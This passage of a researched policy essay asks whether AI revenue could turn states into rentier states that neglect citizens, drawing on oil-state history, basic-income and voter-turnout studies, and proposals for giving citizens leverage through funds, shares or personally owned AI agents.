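Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who neglect others because they benefit from it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe neglect that nobody has to choose. Politicians may stay in office and citizens may keep the vote while both rely more and more on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws. The paper also allows for a milder outcome in which crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, but citizens have less and less say. That outcome is closer to the Gulf states than to Equatorial Guinea, except that the government would no longer need even its citizens' acquiescence.

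### Is AI enough like oil?

The resource curse is weaker evidence than Drago's essay suggested. Besides the dispute over democracy, economists disagree about whether resource wealth slows growth. The Belfer Center's *Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy* reports that, across 113 countries, growth from 1970 to 2024 was about 0.9 percentage points a year lower where fuels and minerals made up half of exports. But the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, in a 2009 paper discussed in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, found that resource wealth was associated with higher growth on average and had no consistent effect on institutions.

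One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show much. A reply quoted historical work on how revenue shapes governments. In nineteenth-century Peru, for instance, income from guano, a fertiliser, let the state abolish other taxes and put off building a proper administration. This supports the idea that easy revenue changes a state, but neither this history nor slow growth shows that the state will let its people go hungry. Drago and Laine could give up the resource curse and still argue from incentives, but their prediction about AI would then have much less historical support.

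Competition could also keep AI rents small. Oil producers can restrict supply, and no customer can make more oil. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* points out that a business can switch from one AI model to another by changing a setting. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge. Drago replies in effect that AI is worse than oil because it never runs out, so a state funded by it would never need to diversify. But even if the technology lasts, a company can lose its lead and the rents that depend on it.

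Falling rents would not save people's jobs, because if AI became cheap for everyone, employers would have even more reason to replace workers. The savings would go to whoever bought the AI or its products. Carvalho makes this point in his account of how elites might lose interest in public welfare. He thinks cheap AI would reduce the power of the leading AI companies, but that elites could stop depending on workers whether or not those companies made large profits. He also calls the scenario a "tail risk," an unlikely but very bad outcome, whereas Drago and Laine treat neglect as the default.

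Governments may also fail to capture the rents. Oil governments had to take theirs from foreign companies, and private companies own most advanced AI. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies can move the ownership of software to affiliates in low-tax countries, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a new tax could drive mobile activities abroad. Unlike software, oil fields cannot be moved and data centres are hard to move, but most countries that use AI will not host the leading companies or their data centres.

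A government that lost its income taxes and could not tax AI would be poor rather than rentier. It might cut welfare because it had no money, even if its leaders wanted to keep it. The proposed warning sign could miss this, since corporate taxes might never rise. Carvalho expects governments in this position to strike deals with the AI industry, which would then have a say in what they fund. These governments would depend on the industry rather than on their citizens.

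An oil ruler can rely entirely on foreign customers, but AI companies also sell at home. If people lose their wages, many of the businesses that buy AI will lose their own customers, so companies and governments have a reason to keep money in people's hands, at least for a while. Drago and Laine reply that owners could direct production to their own goals, such as territory or colonies on Mars, and that much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers. That is possible in principle, but it would need an economy very different from today's, since consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

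*AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a much more optimistic forecast, in which AI enlarges the tax base and governments spend the extra revenue on schools, health and infrastructure. This could well happen, but more revenue makes such spending affordable without guaranteeing it. Equatorial Guinea could have afforded schools and clinics like Oman's but didn't provide them.

Oil states still need people to run them, and this is the difference that most favours Drago and Laine's argument. But a ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would not necessarily feel safe. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that AI agents have no loyalty or sense of honour for a ruler to appeal to, that hackers might misuse them, and that he would face more redundant and disaffected citizens. Laine was unsure whether automated armies would make coups easier, because fewer people would have to go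 along with a coup, but software could control an army more tightly than custom does.

A ruler who feared hackers or rivals inside his palace could spend more on security or give the rivals a larger share of the revenue, but he would have little reason to build schools. Without the rebellion in Dhofar, Oman's palace coup might only have changed who kept the oil money.

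## Would a basic income paid from AI profits leave citizens without leverage?

Drago and Laine mainly fear that governments funded by AI revenue will stop supporting their people. The Chinese sociologist Sun Liping (2026), in *要警惕技术乌托邦主义* ("Beware of Technological Utopianism"), worries about what happens if governments do pay. He imagines a society in which machines do the work and everyone receives a universal basic income (UBI), and he calls it the ultimate rentier state.

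Sun applies rentier theory to income from automation, which would depend as little on ordinary people's work as oil income does. The basic income would buy their obedience, and they would eventually stop asking for jobs, a chance to get ahead, or even a right to the payment itself. He thinks they would have less bargaining power than Gulf citizens because the state would get almost no revenue from them.

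But a government has reason to buy obedience only if it thinks disobedience could hurt it, and people who can hurt a government have some bargaining power. Sun's essay therefore contains two different fears. One is that payments would make people politically passive. The other is that people nobody needs could not defend their payments, however active they were.

### Does a regular payment make people passive?

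In a large American trial, non-profits gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Broockman and colleagues report in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024) that the money had no effect on political participation, trust in government or support for democracy. There was some evidence that recipients came to think work more important, which does not suggest that the money made them content to be idle.

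Recipients in the trial thought slightly better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests this may be because people in a better mood feel warmer towards whoever is in office. A government that paid the money itself might get more gratitude, and recipients might also be afraid to criticise it. The trial could not test either possibility because the money came from non-profits.

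From January 2017 to December 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about what they would have received in unemployment benefit, and let them keep it if they found work or stopped looking. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) compared their voting records with those of about 173,000 other unemployed people. The basic income raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36 percent, and the effect lasted into national elections after the payments ended.

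Extra money probably doesn't explain the rise in turnout. Only recipients who found jobs ended up with more income than they would otherwise have had, and their turnout did not rise. Turnout rose among those who stayed unemployed and no longer had to satisfy an official to keep their benefit. Surveys also found that recipients had more trust in politics and more confidence that they could influence it. Comparing people who found jobs with people who didn't is less reliable than the experiment itself, but it suggests that the terms of a payment can matter as much as its size.

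Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually about a month before election day. In *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (2025), James, Rivera and Smith estimate that a 10 percent larger dividend, or about $190, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among the young and the poor. Everyone gets the same amount in a given year, and Alaska has elected a governor only about a dozen times since 1982, so a few unusual elections could have influenced the estimate.

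Other windfalls have had similar or smaller effects. Geys and Sørensen found that winning money in a Norwegian lottery shortly before an election made people 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, studied families who received regular unconditional payments. The parents voted no more or less than before, but children from the poorer families voted more as adults.

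These studies give little evidence that cash stops people from voting. But nearly everyone in them lived in a country where most adults worked, and none of the payments was large enough to replace a normal wage for life. Voting is also easy in Finland or Alaska. People who keep voting there might still be unwilling to risk a secure income by joining an illegal protest if they lived in an autocracy.

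Rentier theory also predicts that people will watch a government less closely when it spends oil money than when it spends their taxes. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) tested this with 1,863 people in Indonesia. People she prompted to think about taxes did more to monitor the local government and oppose its leaders than people she prompted to think about windfalls. But when she also told people how the government spent its money, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group did.

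De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, found no difference even without such information. They told people in Ghana and Uganda about money their government expected to receive from taxes, oil or foreign aid, then asked them to sign a petition against corruption or give money to groups that monitor spending. About half did so, whatever the source. Members of parliament in both countries also saw little difference between the three sources. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests people may feel all public money belongs to them, and may barely notice taxes hidden in prices.

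People in these experiments could think of something as theirs without having paid for it, though hearing a short statement about oil money is very different from living on it for thirty years. If citizens thought of AI income in the same way, a government that published its accounts might face as many demands as one funded by taxes, but citizens would still need some way to make it respond.

### Can people defend payments when nobody needs them?

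Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and kept its democracy. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and courts, when it found its first large oil field in 1969. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote.

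Norway's oil fund doesn't send citizens cheques. Since 2017, the government has followed a rule that lets it spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or some $9,000 a person, through the budget that parliament votes on. Norwegians have therefore kept control of a very large rent through ordinary elections. But they also work, pay high taxes and serve as conscripts, so their government still depends on them. Norway shows that oil need not destroy a democracy under those conditions, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the government stopped depending on its people.

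Alaska is closer to Sun's imagined society, although its residents still work. It has had no state income tax since 1980, and for decades oil paid for most of its government. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alaska Permanent Fund*, the price of its oil fell from about $108 a barrel in the 2014 budget year to $50 in 2017, and state revenue fell by 80 percent. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the state's dividend to residents, so each person received $1,022.

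A state senator and two former legislators sued over the Alaska Permanent Fund's dividend. Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but the state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution did not guarantee the dividend. The legislature had to approve the money every year, like other spending, and the governor could veto it.

Voters could still punish the politicians responsible. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. To help pay for it, Dunleavy tried to make deep cuts to the state university's funding, which set off a recall campaign against him. Since then, the legislature has mostly kept the dividend below the amount set by the old formula.

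Alaskans thus had enough power to make cutting the dividend politically dangerous, but not enough to restore it. Their main opponents were other Alaskans who wanted to spend the money on schools and services, not a ruler who wanted it for himself. All sides accepted the court's ruling and the election results.

Pensioners may be a better comparison. Most have stopped working, and governments gain little economically from keeping them comfortable, yet pensions are among the hardest benefits for a democracy to cut. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to need pensions themselves. A population living on a basic income would have even more votes and a stronger common interest in the payment. But votes matter only if officials count them honestly and police and soldiers obey the winner, and a leader who used AI to do those jobs might be able to ignore an election.

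### Could a government afford it?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a basic income if AI created no new jobs. In his model, the basic income a government can afford equals the public's share of the income from automated capital, after deducting operating costs. Nayebi puts that share at 15 percent today and assumes a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP, or roughly $800 a month for each American.

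If operating costs are ignored, a 15 percent public share of AI profits could pay for the basic income only if automated capital earned 73 percent of GDP. With a 33 percent share, it would need to earn 33 percent of GDP. Nayebi estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund the basic income with the 15 percent share, and about three times as productive with the 33 percent share.

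These estimates depend heavily on how the model represents better AI. Nayebi assumes that it gives automated tasks more weight in the economy. He points out that if it instead made each machine produce more, the benefit would shrink towards zero, because automated goods would become cheap and people would spend more of their money on work that only humans could do. Better AI would then make a basic income harder to fund from AI profits.

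The model also implies that a basic income is easier to fund when a few companies control AI, because with little competition they can charge more and make larger profits for the government to collect. But part of the basic income would then just return what people had lost to higher prices. The government would also have to be careful not to offend the few companies that funded its citizens' income, so citizens may have the least say over the payment when it is easiest to fund.

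Drago and Laine object that a country that could afford the payment might still fall behind its rivals. The danger depends on how fast economies are growing. Suppose two economies start out equal and one grows by 10 percent a year, while paying a basic income slows the other from 10 percent to 8. After twenty years, the faster-growing economy would be 44 percent larger. If the rates were 30 and 20 percent, it would be five times as large, which could make that country a serious military threat.

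Rich democracies already spend about a fifth of GDP on pensions, health and other social programmes without being conquered by governments that spend less. But some of that spending helps people work, which a basic income would not do if AI did all the work. Governments could agree to tax AI companies at similar rates, so that no government gained by refusing to pay a basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would cooperate in time.

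### What could citizens withhold or enforce?

A basic income set in each year's budget gives people little protection beyond their votes, as Alaskans found. But if it is truly unconditional and everyone receives it, it has one advantage over much Gulf welfare, because a government can't cut it without angering everyone at once. A government can punish a single critic by taking away a public job, and Kuwait has ended people's claim to benefits by revoking their citizenship.

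If citizens had a constitutional right to the payment, they could go to court to defend it, and a government would have to break the law openly to stop paying. This could matter a great deal under a government that obeys judges. But someone still has to enforce the right, and a ruler may suspend the constitution, as Kuwait's emir did with parts of his country's.

People could also have a claim on the AI companies or data centres that earn the money. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Epoch AI compares plans for sharing AI wealth mainly by who would control the capital. A sovereign wealth fund distributes the income but leaves the government in control of the capital. Other plans give individuals the assets themselves, sometimes with limits on selling them.

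A fund can save income for later generations and keep some of it out of the yearly budget. But it also gives the government money that does not depend on taxpayers. Gulf rulers also have such funds and are already using them to invest in AI. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, a planned $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched an AI company, Humain, in 2025. If these investments succeed, Gulf rulers could replace some of their oil income with AI income without having to tax their citizens.

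Individual shares would give people a legal claim to profits without routing the money through the state budget, and perhaps a vote on how companies behaved. Poor owners might sell their shares to pay their bills, and ownership would soon become concentrated again. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling in protest or to raise money in an emergency. Owners would still rely on the state to protect their property, though a government might find it harder to seize millions of people's shares than to cut spending on a basic income.

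Three American ideas from 2026 raise the same questions: Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public fund, a possible 5 percent government stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's public benefit fund. If Congress created a fund by ordinary law, a later Congress could drain or abolish it the same way. A 5 percent stake would be too small to control OpenAI, and even if the company paid shareholders $100 billion a year, the government's share would come to only about $15 a year for each American. The stake would also give the government a financial reason to regulate OpenAI leniently. The public can rely on a company's own fund only if someone outside the company can enforce its terms.

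Drago and Laine want people to keep something that governments and companies need. They call their plan "avert, diffuse and democratize." They would first protect society against dangers such as AI-assisted pandemics, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that governments have less reason to centralize control of AI. They would then spread AI widely and make institutions answer more directly to citizens.

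At first, spreading AI would mean building tools that need human direction instead of systems that replace workers. Drago and Laine admit this would not last, but think it would give people time to acquire skills, businesses and a share of the AI economy. They add that if even a few people remained economically valuable, states would still have a reason to invest in people to find those rare talents. That might justify educating every child, but it would give states little reason to support adults who turned out not to have such talents.

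Later, each person would have AI agents that followed their judgement and earned income for them. The state would tax the person rather than the agent, and AI systems could not own assets or sit on company boards. In principle, this would make the government depend on its citizens for revenue again.

That dependence would be real only if citizens could turn the agents off. Gulf citizens have long earned money by lending their names to foreigners who needed a local sponsor to do business. The foreigners did the work, and the citizens' income depended on a rule that the ruler could change. People with AI agents would be in a similar position if the agents ran in a few companies' data centres, because the government could tax the companies directly and order them to keep the agents working. If people ran the agents on their own computers, they could switch them off together, much as workers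 strike. Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have hardware powerful enough for this, but acknowledge that it is still very expensive and that large data centres can run AI more cheaply.
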